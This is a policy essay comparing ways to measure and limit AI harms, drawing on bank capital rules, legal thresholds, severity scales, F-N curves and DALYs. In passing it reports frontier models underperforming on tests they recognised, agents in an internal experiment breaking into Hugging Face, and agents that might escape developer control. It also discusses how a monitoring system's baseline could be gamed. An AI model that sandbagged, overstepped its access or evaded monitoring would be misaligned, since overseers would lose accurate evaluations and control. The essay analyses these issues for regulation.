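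## What risk-based requirements lose without a common scale

Regulators who can't fit every AI harm into one loss distribution can still limit each harm separately. They could cap a developer's expected fraud losses in dollars and the expected number of deaths, without putting a dollar value on a death. But bank rules use their common unit for five purposes, and separate limits would serve most of them poorly.

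### What the common unit does in bank rules

Supervisors add up a bank's risk-weighted assets from loans, trading and operations, and set its minimum capital as a percentage of the total. A bank with moderate risks of every kind may therefore need as much capital as a bank with one large risk. An AI regulator might instead set separate limits on ten harms, all about equally strict. It would then pass a developer at 95% of every limit and fail one at 105% of a single limit with no other risk, although the second developer is almost certainly less dangerous.

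If the regulator instead added up the percentages of each limit used, it would be choosing an exchange rate between harms without announcing it. With limits of $1 billion of fraud and 50 deaths, one death would count as much as $20 million of fraud.

A ranking isn't enough to set risk weights, because the regulator has to know how many times riskier one loan is than another. Suppose a regulator can only rank AI models in three tiers. One developer sells 30 million hours a year of a tier 2 model, and another sells 10 million hours of a tier 3 model. With weights of 1, 2 and 3 for the tiers, the first developer has 60 million weighted hours and the second has 30 million. With weights of 1, 10 and 100, the figures are 300 million and 1 billion. Both sets of weights fit the ranking, so the ranking alone doesn't determine which developer needs the larger buffer.

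Bank rules also lower a bank's required capital in proportion to the loss a safeguard prevents. If better collateral halved the share that a bank would lose on the €100 million loan from the first section, the capital for that loan would fall from €7.39 million to about €3.7 million. Under separate limits, a developer already below a limit gains nothing by going lower.

Separate limits also give no way to compare safeguards against different harms. In a year, a phishing filter might prevent $300 million of fraud and DNA screening might prevent 30 deaths. Screening removes more harm only if a death is valued at more than $10 million. Some safeguards reduce one harm and increase another. Restricting a model to vetted customers might prevent five deaths but deny the model to defenders who would have stopped $60 million of fraud. The restriction then reduces total harm only if a death is valued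 at more than $12 million.

Complying with a rule costs companies money, so a regulator can compare that cost directly with the harm prevented if the harm is also expressed in money. Suppose a rule would cost $2 billion a year and prevent $500 million of fraud and 100 deaths. Its benefits exceed its cost if preventing a death is valued at more than $15 million. A regulator who won't set that value can still publish the net cost of $15 million per death prevented and let legislators judge. This works only if deaths are the only harm without a monetary value. If the rule also prevented some damage to public trust, nobody could say how to divide the remaining $1.5 billion between the two benefits.

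### Two developers

Comparing firms is the job that matters most to the firms themselves, because it decides who faces the stricter rule. Suppose developer A has an expected yearly harm of $5 billion and 10 deaths, and developer B has $1 billion and 300 deaths. With v as the value of one death, the two are equally harmful when:

$5 billion + 10v = $1 billion + 300v

v = $4 billion / 290 ≈ $13.8 million

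Developer A is worse below that value and B is worse above it. Official American values lie on both sides:

| Value per death | Developer A | Developer B | Which is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million, roughly the figure at average world income | $5.02 billion | $1.60 billion | A, by a factor of 3.1 |
| $11.7 million, the Environmental Protection Agency | $5.12 billion | $4.51 billion | A, by 13% |
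| $13.7 million, the Department of Transportation for 2024 | $5.14 billion | $5.11 billion | A, by 0.5% |
| $14.2 million, the same department for 2025 | $5.14 billion | $5.26 billion | B, by 2% |
| $26 million, the withdrawn figure for children | $5.26 billion | $8.80 billion | B, by 67% |

The Department of Transportation's routine yearly update would have moved the stricter rule from A to B without any change at either company.

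Whether that matters depends on the rule. If requirements were proportional to harm, B's would go from 0.5% below A's to 2% above, which neither company would notice much. The same update could have a large effect under a rule with tiers. If the strict tier began at $5.2 billion, raising the value from $13.7 million to $14.2 million per death would move B into it but not A. Larger disagreements about the value would also change proportional requirements substantially. At $2 million per death, A would need three times as much capital as B, and at $26 million, B would need 1.7 times as much as A.

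Counting in deaths instead of dollars doesn't avoid the problem, because the regulator would need the same rate to convert A's $5 billion into deaths. At $13.8 million per death, each developer's total would be about 372 deaths.

A regulator without an exchange rate between harms can still rank some developers. A developer with $6 billion in losses and 400 deaths is worse than both A and B at any value of life. Such cases become rarer as more kinds of harm are counted. If developers' rankings on different harms were unrelated, the chance that one of two developers was worse on every harm would be 1 in 2 with two harms and 1 in 16 with five. The real chance is probably higher, because a developer with more users tends to cause more of every harm, but this effect is weakest between developers of similar size.

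In practice, a regulator may not get figures this comparable. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lets developers express a risk as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format, so A could report a range in euros while B reports "moderate". They add that, under risk management standards, scales should be comparable but a risk need not be expressed as a single value, and that scores can mislead people who use them to compare different kinds of risk or divide up a budget.

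### Reserves as a share of token revenue

Some proposals from 2026 keep the form of a risk-based requirement without estimating a loss. Peter Chatwell, a former investment bank trader who now works on explainable AI, suggests that developers hold reserves in proportion to their revenue from tokens, the small pieces of text by which they bill customers. The proportion depends partly on how many of a model's outputs have formal verification, meaning a mathematical proof that they meet a specification:

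| Tier | Kind of model | Outputs with formal verification | Reserve, share of token revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restricted to one domain, with proven limits on its outputs | Over 80% | 1% to 3% |
| 2 | General, with standard evaluations and strong outside testing | Some | 5% to 10% |
| 3 | Highly capable and autonomous, with reasoning nobody can verify | Few or none | 20% to 35% or more |

The percentage reflects how hard a model is to check and the revenue reflects how much it earns, but neither measures harm. Anterola and colleagues estimated that a model anyone can download would add twice as much cybercrime as the same model on the company's servers, but a free download earns no token revenue, so its reserve would be zero. The reserve would also be zero for an internal experiment like the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A developer that doubled its prices and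 lost a third of its customers would need a larger reserve even though fewer people used its model.

Chatwell's percentages are illustrative, and he doesn't derive them from any estimate of harm. He wants independent alignment researchers to produce and check the metrics, but someone would still have to decide that the worst tier should get 35% rather than 10%.

A developer could lower its tier by adding outputs that are easy to verify. Suppose 700 of every 1,000 outputs have proofs. If the developer adds 600 easy ones, such as sums that a program can check, 1,300 of 1,600 outputs (81%) have proofs, which meets the verification level for the lowest tier. It could also bundle tokens with storage and office software and attribute most of the price to the software.

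The percentages also overstate the incentive, because the developer keeps its reserve. Suppose money costs the developer 10 percentage points a year more than the reserve earns. With $10 billion of token revenue, a 35% reserve would cost $350 million a year and a 3% reserve $30 million. The developer would stay in the top tier if an unrestricted model were worth more than the extra $320 million a year.

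One reader objected that banks hold capital because they pose financial risks, while people worried about misaligned AI mostly fear extinction and lost livelihoods. Chatwell agreed that the non-financial risks are more important, but replied that the financial side is the part policymakers can control and "probably the only stick they have to hand". He also expects investors to mark down developers with large requirements, which would make safety research profitable. This is a reasonable argument for charging developers whose models nobody can check. A legislature could make this argument without claiming that a tier 3 model is ten times as dangerous as a tier 1 model, but the percentages would then be tax rates, and calling them bank-style risk weights would be misleading.

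### Compute multiplied by autonomy and reach

The early-warning system that Mehta models on Basel III doesn't ask developers to hold money. Its buffers are testing, audits and restrictions, so nobody has to ask what sum would make up for a death. The size of the buffer depends mainly on a measure called Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR):

ECAR = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for the most autonomous and the most widely deployed system in the industry. In Mehta's worked example, a developer uses a model internally as a research agent. The model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and the best guesses are 0.70 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach, which gives an ECAR of 3.15 × 10^25. Because the developer has revealed only part of what the agent can do, the supervisor uses the upper ends of the plausible ranges:

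3 × 10^26 × 0.85 × 0.25 = 6.4 × 10^25

That puts the model in the strictest tier, which begins at 5 × 10^25. Mehta attributes this to the developer's partial disclosure, and he wants secrecy to put developers at a disadvantage. Even if the developer proved that autonomy was exactly 0.70, the upper end of the range for reach would still give 5.25 × 10^25, so the developer would also have to narrow that range to leave the tier.

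Hours of testing, weighted by the testers' independence and access, also add to the buffer, as does a score for how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. The model falls short on both, so the developer has to isolate the model from most of the network, stop it writing to a system that feeds the company's products, freeze its user base and pay for an independent evaluation.

ECAR multiplies measures of a system's size, autonomy and reach. Mehta would apply it to internal systems first and could extend it to public releases later. Two systems with the same training compute would then get equal scores if one had an autonomy of 0.9 and a reach of 0.1, and the other had the reverse. The first might be an agent that could escape its developer's control, and the second a chatbot that misinforms millions of people. The score therefore trades off loss of control against epistemic damage,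 although nobody has compared the two harms.

Scores can also fall when a system hasn't changed. If somebody deployed an agent twice as autonomous as today's leader, the upper autonomy score in the example would drop from 0.85 to about 0.43, and the corresponding ECAR would drop to 3.2 × 10^25, below the strictest tier. If every agent in the industry became twice as autonomous at once, no autonomy score would change. This is a problem for Mehta's Capability Surge Index, which tightens buffers when the industry's total ECAR grows fast, because ECAR wouldn't reflect the rise in autonomy, the most worrying part of the growth. The index also includes benchmark trends and tests for dangerous capabilities, which might detect it.

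Under Mehta's plan, a government coordinator would oversee the scores, using standard tables that any trained evaluator would apply in the same way. He suggests that in the United States the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, could receive reports and CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, could evaluate them. Neither has the power to require reports, so he proposes a voluntary pilot. All his thresholds are illustrative.

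Mehta expects developers to game the measures, as banks did when they chose favourable assumptions for their own models. The Basel Committee responded with a floor, so banks can't use their models to reduce their risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the standard formulas' result. For AI, Mehta proposes the standard tables as a floor, publication of both the developer's own score and the standard one, and outside audits.

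Testing hours look easiest to inflate. The model in the example has 588 weighted hours and needs 1,000. An independent institute with full access could make up the difference with 412 hours of work. The developer's own testers, whose hours count for 0.3 each, would need 1,373, which is less than one person's working year. Mehta suggests discounting hours that repeat earlier tests, which is essential when the shortfall is this easy to close.

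He also anticipates the objection that such ratios only look rigorous and could give false assurance. He answers that pilot exercises would calibrate the measures and show where they are wrong. The exercises would record how fast people respond to simulated incidents, how many fixes they adopt and how well they report. But these measurements can't show whether a system with twice the ECAR does twice the harm.

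### A risk budget without an observed loss

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, describe software that would monitor a deployed AI system and reconfigure it when its risk exceeded a budget. They define risk as expected harm, with a loss function that gives every possible outcome one number, so the definition assumes a common scale. The software infers separate ratings from 0 to 1 for the risk from the datasets, the hardware and the model. It does this using the system's inputs and outputs, without observing the loss function or the probabilities of the outcomes.

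In the paper's invented example, a clinician asks an AI assistant about taking two medicines together, and it answers confidently that no special review is needed. Nearly all its earlier answers to similar questions were cautious. The software infers that the datasets are the likely cause and models their hidden risk level as a bell curve with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The rating is the probability that this level is above zero, and at 97.7% it far exceeds the 30% threshold. The software then cuts off an unreliable source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant may give a confident answer.

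The rating measures the software's confidence that something is wrong with the data, so it would be the same whether the drug combination caused a rash or killed the patient. With a spread of 0.5 instead of 0.25, the rating would fall to 84%, and the example's rule would select a milder response, which doesn't require the two sources to agree. Greater uncertainty would therefore make the software's response milder, whereas it makes Mehta's controls stricter.

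The ratings also don't add up to a budget. In the definition, the total budget is the sum of three amounts of expected harm, one for each source. In the example, the thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 are probability cut-offs, so their sum of 0.7 isn't an amount of harm.

Banerjee and Raju prove that a system will stay within its true budgets with a chosen probability if several conditions hold. One is that the software's estimates of the chance of exceeding a budget are accurate to within a known margin. Checking this would require measuring the actual harm in a set of cases, using the loss function that the software has no access to.

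The system's operator would presumably set its own budgets, subject to the law. Experts would also rate the components before use, which Banerjee and Raju compare to film classification. An operator could choose generous thresholds or give the software a biased set of past cases to learn from. It could also let the system behave recklessly during the period the software treats as normal. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that a harmful answer may be statistically unsurprising.

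The ratings could still help an operator follow one system over time. After the change to its sources, the medical assistant's predicted rating drops to about 2%, which suggests that the change helped. But if the assistant and a power-grid controller were both rated 30%, the ratings would not help a regulator decide which to inspect first.

### Bank weights are negotiated too

Defenders of these schemes can reply that the first international risk weights for banks weren't careful measurements either. The Basel accord of 1988 gave every company loan a weight of 100%, whether the borrower was a large manufacturer or a start-up, and most home mortgages 50%. Government debt had a weight of zero if the country belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. When South Korea joined in December 1996, the weight on long-term loans to its banks fell from 100% to 20%, and a year later the country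 needed a rescue from the International Monetary Fund.

Politics still affects the weights. When the EU introduced Basel III in 2013, an extra buffer raised the effective minimum from 8% to 10.5% of risk-weighted assets. To protect lending to small firms, legislators multiplied the requirement for those loans by 0.7619 (8 divided by 10.5), which kept it at its previous level. They derived the factor from the two minimums rather than from an estimate of losses.

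So a rough weight can be worth having. It holds every bank to the same standard and requires some capital where a bank might otherwise hold almost none. Crude weights for AI could do this too, and they would let a regulator add risks and compare firms, which only requires everyone to use the same numbers. Other uses need the numbers to be roughly right, because if a weight is off by a factor of ten, developers will spend money on the wrong safeguards and the regulator will misjudge which rules are worth their cost.

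Bank negotiators also had less to settle. They argued about how much a bank was likely to lose on a mortgage compared with a company loan, but never about whether a euro lost on one was as bad as a euro lost on the other. Negotiators of AI requirements would have to agree on both how likely each harm is and how bad it is compared with other harms.

Banking losses can also show that a risk weight was wrong. When Greece restructured its debt in 2012, banks that had held Greek bonds at a risk weight of zero could count their losses, although the EU still kept the zero weight for member states' debt in their own currency. No comparable event would show that an autonomy score of 0.70 should have been 0.35.

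If the weights will be negotiated anyway, it matters a lot who negotiates them. Lawfare's *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes borrowing an institution from finance, but not finance's risk numbers. An industry-funded body would write and enforce audit rules, pay its staff market wages and bring in safety researchers from the developers. The author accepts that the industry might capture such a body, but argues that AI companies already lobby out of public view and that a formal process would give the government and outsiders a defined role. Such a body could make crude weights more legitimate and update them faster, though it would have no better evidence about harm than anyone else.

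### Rules triggered by capability

A regulator can also tie requirements to what a system can do, without weighting different harms. Ziosi and colleagues report that frontier AI companies mainly use capability thresholds to decide whether a risk is acceptable. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in which crossing a threshold triggers stronger security and limits on release. Some laws use training compute as a stand-in for capability. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26.

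The case for triggers is strong when the danger is large. Suppose a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, and safeguards that cost $100 million a year would prevent 1,000 expected deaths. The safeguards are worth their cost if a life is valued at more than $100,000, which is about the figure for Ethiopia. A regulator could be wrong about the value of a life by a factor of a hundred and still reach the right decision. The precise value matters only in close cases, such as developers A and B, and it would be a mistake to delay obvious safeguards until economists had settled it.

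Unlike loss records, triggers also work before anyone has been hurt. A developer can run a test itself, such as the 32-step simulated attack, and find out in advance what it will be required to do.

Developers can game these rules as well. Mehta notes that fixed thresholds encourage developers to behave strategically near the threshold, and that frontier models have sometimes underperformed on tests they recognised. He would set the ordinary buffer using slower-moving measures and tighten it immediately when a model crosses a danger threshold. The EU's Code of Practice requires a safety margin, which Ziosi and colleagues say must allow for weak testing, later improvements in the model and safeguards that users get around. A regulator can express such a margin in test scores without estimating losses.

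Triggers don't scale requirements with danger, since a model just below the line faces no extra requirements and one just above it faces all of them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes oversight proportionate to risk, so that low-risk training runs aren't slowed, but it would index the rules to computing power. A weather forecasting model could then face stricter oversight than a model that designs toxins, because it may use more computing power.

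Safeguards are also only partly rewarded, because a developer must meet the standard its model has triggered but gets no credit for exceeding it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that existing thresholds do little to specify who may use a capability once it exists. Anterola and colleagues estimate that the cybercrime added by one model was about 200 times larger with public access than with access limited to vetted customers. MAIAM would use the same thresholds to decide which customers may have which capabilities. That would at least tie the rules to access, one of the largest influences on harm.

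Requirements triggered by separate thresholds don't account for the total of many small risks. A model just below the thresholds for cyberattacks, biology and persuasion triggers no requirements, and neither do twenty such models from different companies, although together they may do more harm than one model that exceeds one threshold.

Comparing firms is less urgent when each threshold has its own required safeguards. If A's model crosses a threshold for cyberattacks and B's crosses one for biological weapons, each developer has to adopt the matching safeguards, and the regulator doesn't need to decide which company is worse. The $13.8 million break-even doesn't affect what either must do, but it matters again if the regulator has to divide twenty inspectors between them.

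## Scales that do without money or use it only in part

Capability triggers don't require any measure of harm. A regulator who wants to measure harm can count deaths or years of healthy life lost, or rate severity on a scale. Several laws and company policies already use such measures alongside a sum of money.

### Deaths or dollars

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that, in a single incident, a frontier model will play a significant part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or in causing more than $1 billion of property damage, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's RAISE Act now has the same definition, according to the amending bill published by the New York State Senate. Developers may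 not make materially false or misleading statements about such risks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* similarly defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.

The table counts anyone killed or seriously injured as a casualty. If both ways of reaching the threshold are equally serious, dividing the money by the number of casualties gives an exchange rate between the two.

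| Text | Casualties | Damage | Implied rate per casualty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, earlier version | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | $10 million |
| SB 53, as enacted | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
| RAISE Act, before amendment | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | $10 million |
| RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI | Thousands | Hundreds of billions | About $100 million |

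OpenAI's wording allows any rate from about $20 million per person ($200 billion for nearly 10,000 people) to about $500 million per person (nearly $1 trillion for 2,000 people).

The $20 million is higher than any official American value of a statistical life except the withdrawn one for children, but lawmakers probably never meant it as a value. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes an earlier version of SB 53 that set the number of people at 100. Legislators later halved that number and left the $1 billion unchanged, which doubled the implied rate, but nobody seems to have argued that a life had become twice as valuable. New York made the same change for a different reason. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* gives the original figure as 100, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026)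 recounts how the governor and the bill's sponsor then agreed to replace much of the text with California's, presumably including the 50.

The definition also treats a serious injury as equal to a death. The US Department of Transportation values an injury it classes as serious at 10.5% of a death, or about $1.5 million. At that value, 51 serious injuries come to about $76 million, a thirteenth of the property damage that the law treats as equivalent.

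An either-or threshold can't add different kinds of harm together. An incident that kills 45 people and destroys $900 million of property meets neither threshold, although it reaches 90% of both. Adding the two percentages would fix this, but it would also turn the $20 million per death into a real exchange rate.

The threshold is also of little use for the other purposes of a common unit. It puts a risk of 51 deaths in the same class as a risk of five million, so a safeguard that reduced the toll from five million to 51 would not change the risk's class. Neither state's penalties depend on the size of the harm. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts California's maximum at $1 million per violation, and New York's at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The threshold is adequate for laws that mainly require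 developers to disclose how they manage large risks, because it only has to identify which risks are large.

### Severity bands

A scale with more levels can separate 51 deaths from five million. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) borrows methods from nuclear power and aerospace and uses ten levels of severity. If the lowest level began at one death, the highest at eight billion, and every step multiplied the toll by the same factor, that factor would be about 13. Ten levels can therefore cover everything up to extinction, but death tolls that differ tenfold can fall in the same level.

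Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts using a five-level scale and defined each level separately for ten areas of harm: physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment, civil rights, democratic norms and privacy. An expert could therefore rate the risk of disinformation without considering money.

The levels still imply exchange rates between casualties and money. Level 3 runs up to 99 casualties or $100 million, which is about $1 million per casualty. Level 4 runs up to a million deaths or $10 billion, which is $10,000 per death. Level 5 originally began at $10 billion, but the researchers raised that to $100 billion after pilot tests because some AI-related risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. The change was reasonable, but it multiplied the implied value of a death at the start of level 5 by ten, to the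 $100,000 mentioned earlier. It also left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a level.

The choice of level is harder to defend for harms that have no natural unit. Systematic voter suppression is in level 3, alongside fewer than 100 casualties, and an authoritarian takeover is in level 4. Saeri and colleagues ask how many deaths equal voter suppression, without answering. They also wonder whether a permanent global dictatorship, which they put in level 5 with a million deaths, is closer in severity to 100 million deaths. They suggest a separate expert study of these questions. Raman and colleagues decline to recommend a standard severity scale and would have experts, companies and governments work out thresholds together.

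A scale also misses any harm outside its list of areas. The survey included risks to the welfare of AI systems, but none of its ten areas covered harm to an AI. Instructions to adapt the civil rights column confused the experts, and the researchers left the ratings for these risks out of their main charts.

The UK's *National Risk Register* (2023) has five levels of impact. Its scale for deaths and its scale for economic cost rise at different speeds:

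| Level | Deaths | Economic cost | Cost per death at the bottom of the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | Millions of pounds | £1 million |
| 2 | 9–40 | Tens of millions | £1.1 million |
| 3 | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions | £2.4 million |
| 4 | 201–1,000 | Billions | £5 million |
| 5 | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions | £10 million |

From one level to the next, the money grows tenfold and the deaths only about fivefold, so the implied value of a death is ten times higher in the worst disasters than in the smallest. This large catastrophe premium may result from the use of round numbers. The top level also has no upper limit, so a pandemic that kills 840,000 people, the register's worst case, gets the same score for deaths as an accident that kills 1,001.

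The register scores sudden events. The 2023 edition listed AI among the chronic risks, which develop slowly and are left off its chart. Switzerland's method assigns each level a value in francs, so planners there can add up different harms. British planners can see that a flood and a cyberattack both score 4, which helps them decide what to prepare for but not which of two safeguards to buy.

### What ranks can't do

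Once a scale's levels have numbers, people do arithmetic with them. A common method multiplies a likelihood score by a severity score and colours the result green, amber or red on a grid called a risk matrix. Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) explains why this goes wrong.

In a hypothetical risk matrix, each level of likelihood and severity is ten times the one below. Likelihood runs from 0.01% a year (level 1) to near certainty (level 5), and severity from $1 million (level 1) to $10 billion (level 5).

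| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of a customer database | 0.1% (level 2) | $100 million (level 3) | 6 | $100,000 |
| Attack on a power grid | 0.01% (level 1) | $10 billion (level 5) | 5 | $1 million |

The leak scores higher than the grid attack but has a tenth of its expected loss. Adding the two levels instead of multiplying them would rank the events correctly, with 5 for the leak and 6 for the attack, because equal tenfold steps make the levels logarithms. This doesn't work when the steps are unequal, as they are in the British register. Even with equal steps, scores can't be added across events. The severity scores of ten leaks sum to 30, six times the attack's score, but the ten leaks cost $1 billion and the attack costs $10 billion.

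Cox found that a typical risk matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of risks. When the rarer risks are also the more severe ones, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Frontier AI risks fit this pattern well, ranging from frequent, less severe harms such as phishing to rare, very severe ones such as engineered epidemics.

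Averaging ranks causes a similar problem, because experts with the same mean level can expect very different losses. Saeri and colleagues had each expert spread 100 points of probability across the five levels, and reported the mean level. If one expert gives 50 points each to levels 2 and 5, and another gives 50 each to levels 3 and 4, both means are 3.5. In the survey's financial terms, the first expert expects a loss of at least $50 billion and the second at most about $5 billion.

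In a milder case from the published results, dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and competition between developers all have a mean severity of 3.49. The experts' average probability of a catastrophe, however, is 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 16.6% for competition. Because the survey collected probabilities for every severity level, a regulator can use these instead of the means. A regulator can also use them to estimate one benefit of safeguards. The experts thought that pragmatic measures would cut the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by about ten percentage points over five years, which is far more useful to know than that mean severity would fall by roughly half a point.

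### Curves of frequency against deaths

Safety engineers avoid severity levels by plotting an F-N curve, which shows the estimated yearly frequency (F) of accidents that kill at least N people. A regulator draws a limit line, and an industrial site fails if its curve rises above the line at any point.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive set one point on such a line in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). An accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it is likelier than 1 in 5,000 a year. Analysts usually extend this so that ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer. The Dutch guideline mentioned earlier makes them a hundred times rarer:

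British line: F = 0.01 / N

Dutch line: F = 0.001 / N²

For accidents that kill 50 people, roughly the number in SB 53, the Dutch line allows one in 2.5 million years, which is 500 times stricter than the British line.

The slope reflects a judgment about how heavily to weigh large disasters against smaller ones. Suppose plant A has a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 100 people, and plant B has a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of one that kills 1,000. Under the British line, A is ten times over the limit and B is exactly at it. Under the Dutch line, both are 10,000 times over, so they count as equally bad. The slopes also match the tail indices of fat-tailed losses, 1 for the British line and 2 for the Dutch.

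The curve gives a clear answer for at least one kind of AI misuse without putting a price on life. The British line, extended far beyond its purpose, would allow an event that kills 100,000 people no more than once in ten million years. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of a human-caused epidemic of that size at 0.3% a year before AI matched top virologists, which is 30,000 times higher. The comparison is unfair because the line applies to one factory and the forecast to the whole world, but even if the forecast were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be 30 times over the line.

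Frequencies add, so a regulator can sum the curves of several developers to get one for the industry. If five developers are each exactly at the limit line, the industry's frequency of fatal events is five times the limit, and the regulator has to decide how to divide the permitted frequency among them. Developers also get credit for any safeguard that makes fatal events rarer or less deadly, at least until their curves fall below the line. The curve can't include fraud or lost trust, and its values for the largest events depend on the same untestable probabilities as a 99.9% value-at-risk.

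### Years of healthy life

Health researchers can add deaths to injuries and illness. The disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, counts one lost year of healthy life:

DALYs = years lost to early death + years lived with a condition × its weight

The disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. The Global Burden of Disease project, which compares causes of ill health worldwide, has used about 0.3 for a treated spinal injury that paralyses the legs and 0.145 for mild depression. The project measures early death against one life table for the whole world, so a death at 40 counts as about 50 lost years in both Ethiopia and Norway. This avoids the hundredfold gap between the two countries' values of a statistical life.

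DALYs would also improve on the "death or serious injury" of SB 53, which treats the two alike. If 51 people aged 40 die, the loss is about 2,550 years, compared with about 750 if they lose the use of their legs but live as long as they otherwise would have.

Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) can measure some harms that death counts miss. If a chatbot left a million users mildly depressed for a year, the loss would be 145,000 DALYs, the same as 2,900 deaths at age 40. Anyone who adds up DALYs accepts that mild, temporary suffering can outweigh thousands of deaths if enough people share it, which some people will think absurd.

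The weights used to calculate DALYs come from surveys reported in *Common Values in Assessing Health Outcomes from Disease and Injury* (Salomon et al., 2012). About 30,000 respondents read descriptions of pairs of people with different conditions and chose the healthier person. Their answers were fairly consistent across countries, which is better evidence than any severity scale for AI has. But respondents judged only health, so DALYs don't count the harm to a person who stays healthy while living under an AI system that nobody can correct.

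A regulator can leave money out until the last step, when it has to justify a rule's cost. England's health service has long judged new treatments against a limit of roughly £20,000 to £30,000 per healthy year gained. The hypothetical rule in the previous section had a net cost of $15 million per death prevented. If each victim loses 50 years, that is $300,000 per year, several times the English limit. The health service has to be strict because its budget is fixed, so money spent on one patient is unavailable for another. The money a developer spends on following AI rules would not otherwise go to patients, so the English limit is probably too low for those rules.

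### Surcharges for the largest banks

Bank supervisors have one capital requirement that doesn't start from a loss distribution. The Basel Committee requires global systemically important banks to hold extra capital, based on a score, because the failure of a very large bank would harm people far beyond its creditors.

The score averages five equally weighted categories: size, links with other financial firms, how hard the bank's services are to replace, complexity, and cross-border activity. For each indicator, supervisors divide the bank's figure by the total for a sample of large banks and express the result in hundredths of a percent. A bank with 4% of the total in every category scores 400. Extra capital requirements start at a score of 130 and rise in steps from 1% to 3.5% of risk-weighted assets. A bank scoring 400 must hold an extra 2%.

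Most of the indicators are amounts of money, such as payments processed or derivatives outstanding, but none is an estimate of loss. To decide how much capital a score deserves, supervisors reasoned that the expected damage from any bank's failure should be about the same:

failure probability of large bank × its damage = failure probability of ordinary bank × its damage

If a large bank's failure would do three times as much damage as another bank's, the large bank should be a third as likely to fail. Only the ratio matters, so the unit of damage cancels out. This is attractive for AI because a regulator could require a developer whose systems might do three times as much harm as another's to have safeguards a third as likely to fail, without stating the harm in dollars.

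The Federal Reserve's *Calibrating the GSIB Surcharge* (2015) used decades of large banks' losses to work out how much capital makes failure a third as likely, but no similar record connects hours of testing or access controls to the chance of an AI catastrophe. Bank failures are also easier to compare by how much damage they do, because they all do the same kind of damage. A regulator could score AI developers by their shares of users, autonomous agents, computing power and customers who run critical infrastructure, but equal weights would count one percent of the world's chatbot users as much as one percent of its power companies.

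The score makes firms comparable and lets supervisors combine very different indicators, but it doesn't reward safeguards. It measures the damage a bank's failure would cause and ignores the probability of failure, so a bank can lower its score by shrinking but not by becoming less likely to fail. Markus Behn and colleagues found in *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (2022) that some banks briefly reduce the activities that count toward the score at the end of the year, when supervisors measure them. An AI developer could similarly switch off agents for a short time when its score is measured.

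### Several harms, each with its own limit

Anterola and colleagues measure cybercrime in dollars and biological misuse in casualties. They use the speed of AI progress as the measure for AI systems that automate AI research, which could make loss of control more likely.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's own policies on automated research looked incompatible. Anthropic's threshold is progress at twice the normal rate for a year, and OpenAI's is five times the 2024 rate for "several months". If "several" means three, the two come to the same amount of extra progress:

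(2 − 1) × 12 months = 12 months

(5 − 1) × 3 months = 12 months

Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a limit of five times the earlier rate of progress, sustained for at least three months, which both companies have implicitly accepted. They measure progress with an index that combines many benchmark scores. Claude Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, 16 points above the company's best model 134 days earlier. That is 43.6 points a year, 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4, so the model stayed below the limit.

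This is the only scale here that applies to loss of control before anyone dies. An outsider can calculate it from published scores without having to imagine the catastrophe. But it measures the speed of progress whatever the cause, and only after that progress has happened. A model that was about to speed up research would not show up on the scale until its successor appeared. It is also impossible to say how many casualties equal one extra point of progress.

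Separate units keep each limit easy to explain and let legislators set the limits one at a time, but they don't remove the trade-offs. Suppose a regulator limits every developer to five expected deaths and $500 million of expected fraud a year, and two hypothetical developers, C and D, are exactly at both limits. Each would have to spend 50 cents to prevent another dollar of fraud, but preventing one more death would cost C $30 million and D $4 million.

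If C moved $30 million from protecting lives to fighting fraud, one more person would die and fraud would fall by $60 million. If D moved $4 million the other way, it would save one life and fraud would rise by $8 million. The rule forbids both moves. Forbidding the first implies that a death is worth at least $60 million, while forbidding the second implies that it is worth at most $8 million. The regulator avoided choosing an exchange rate between deaths and dollars but has imposed two that contradict each other, and would not notice without asking the developers for their costs.

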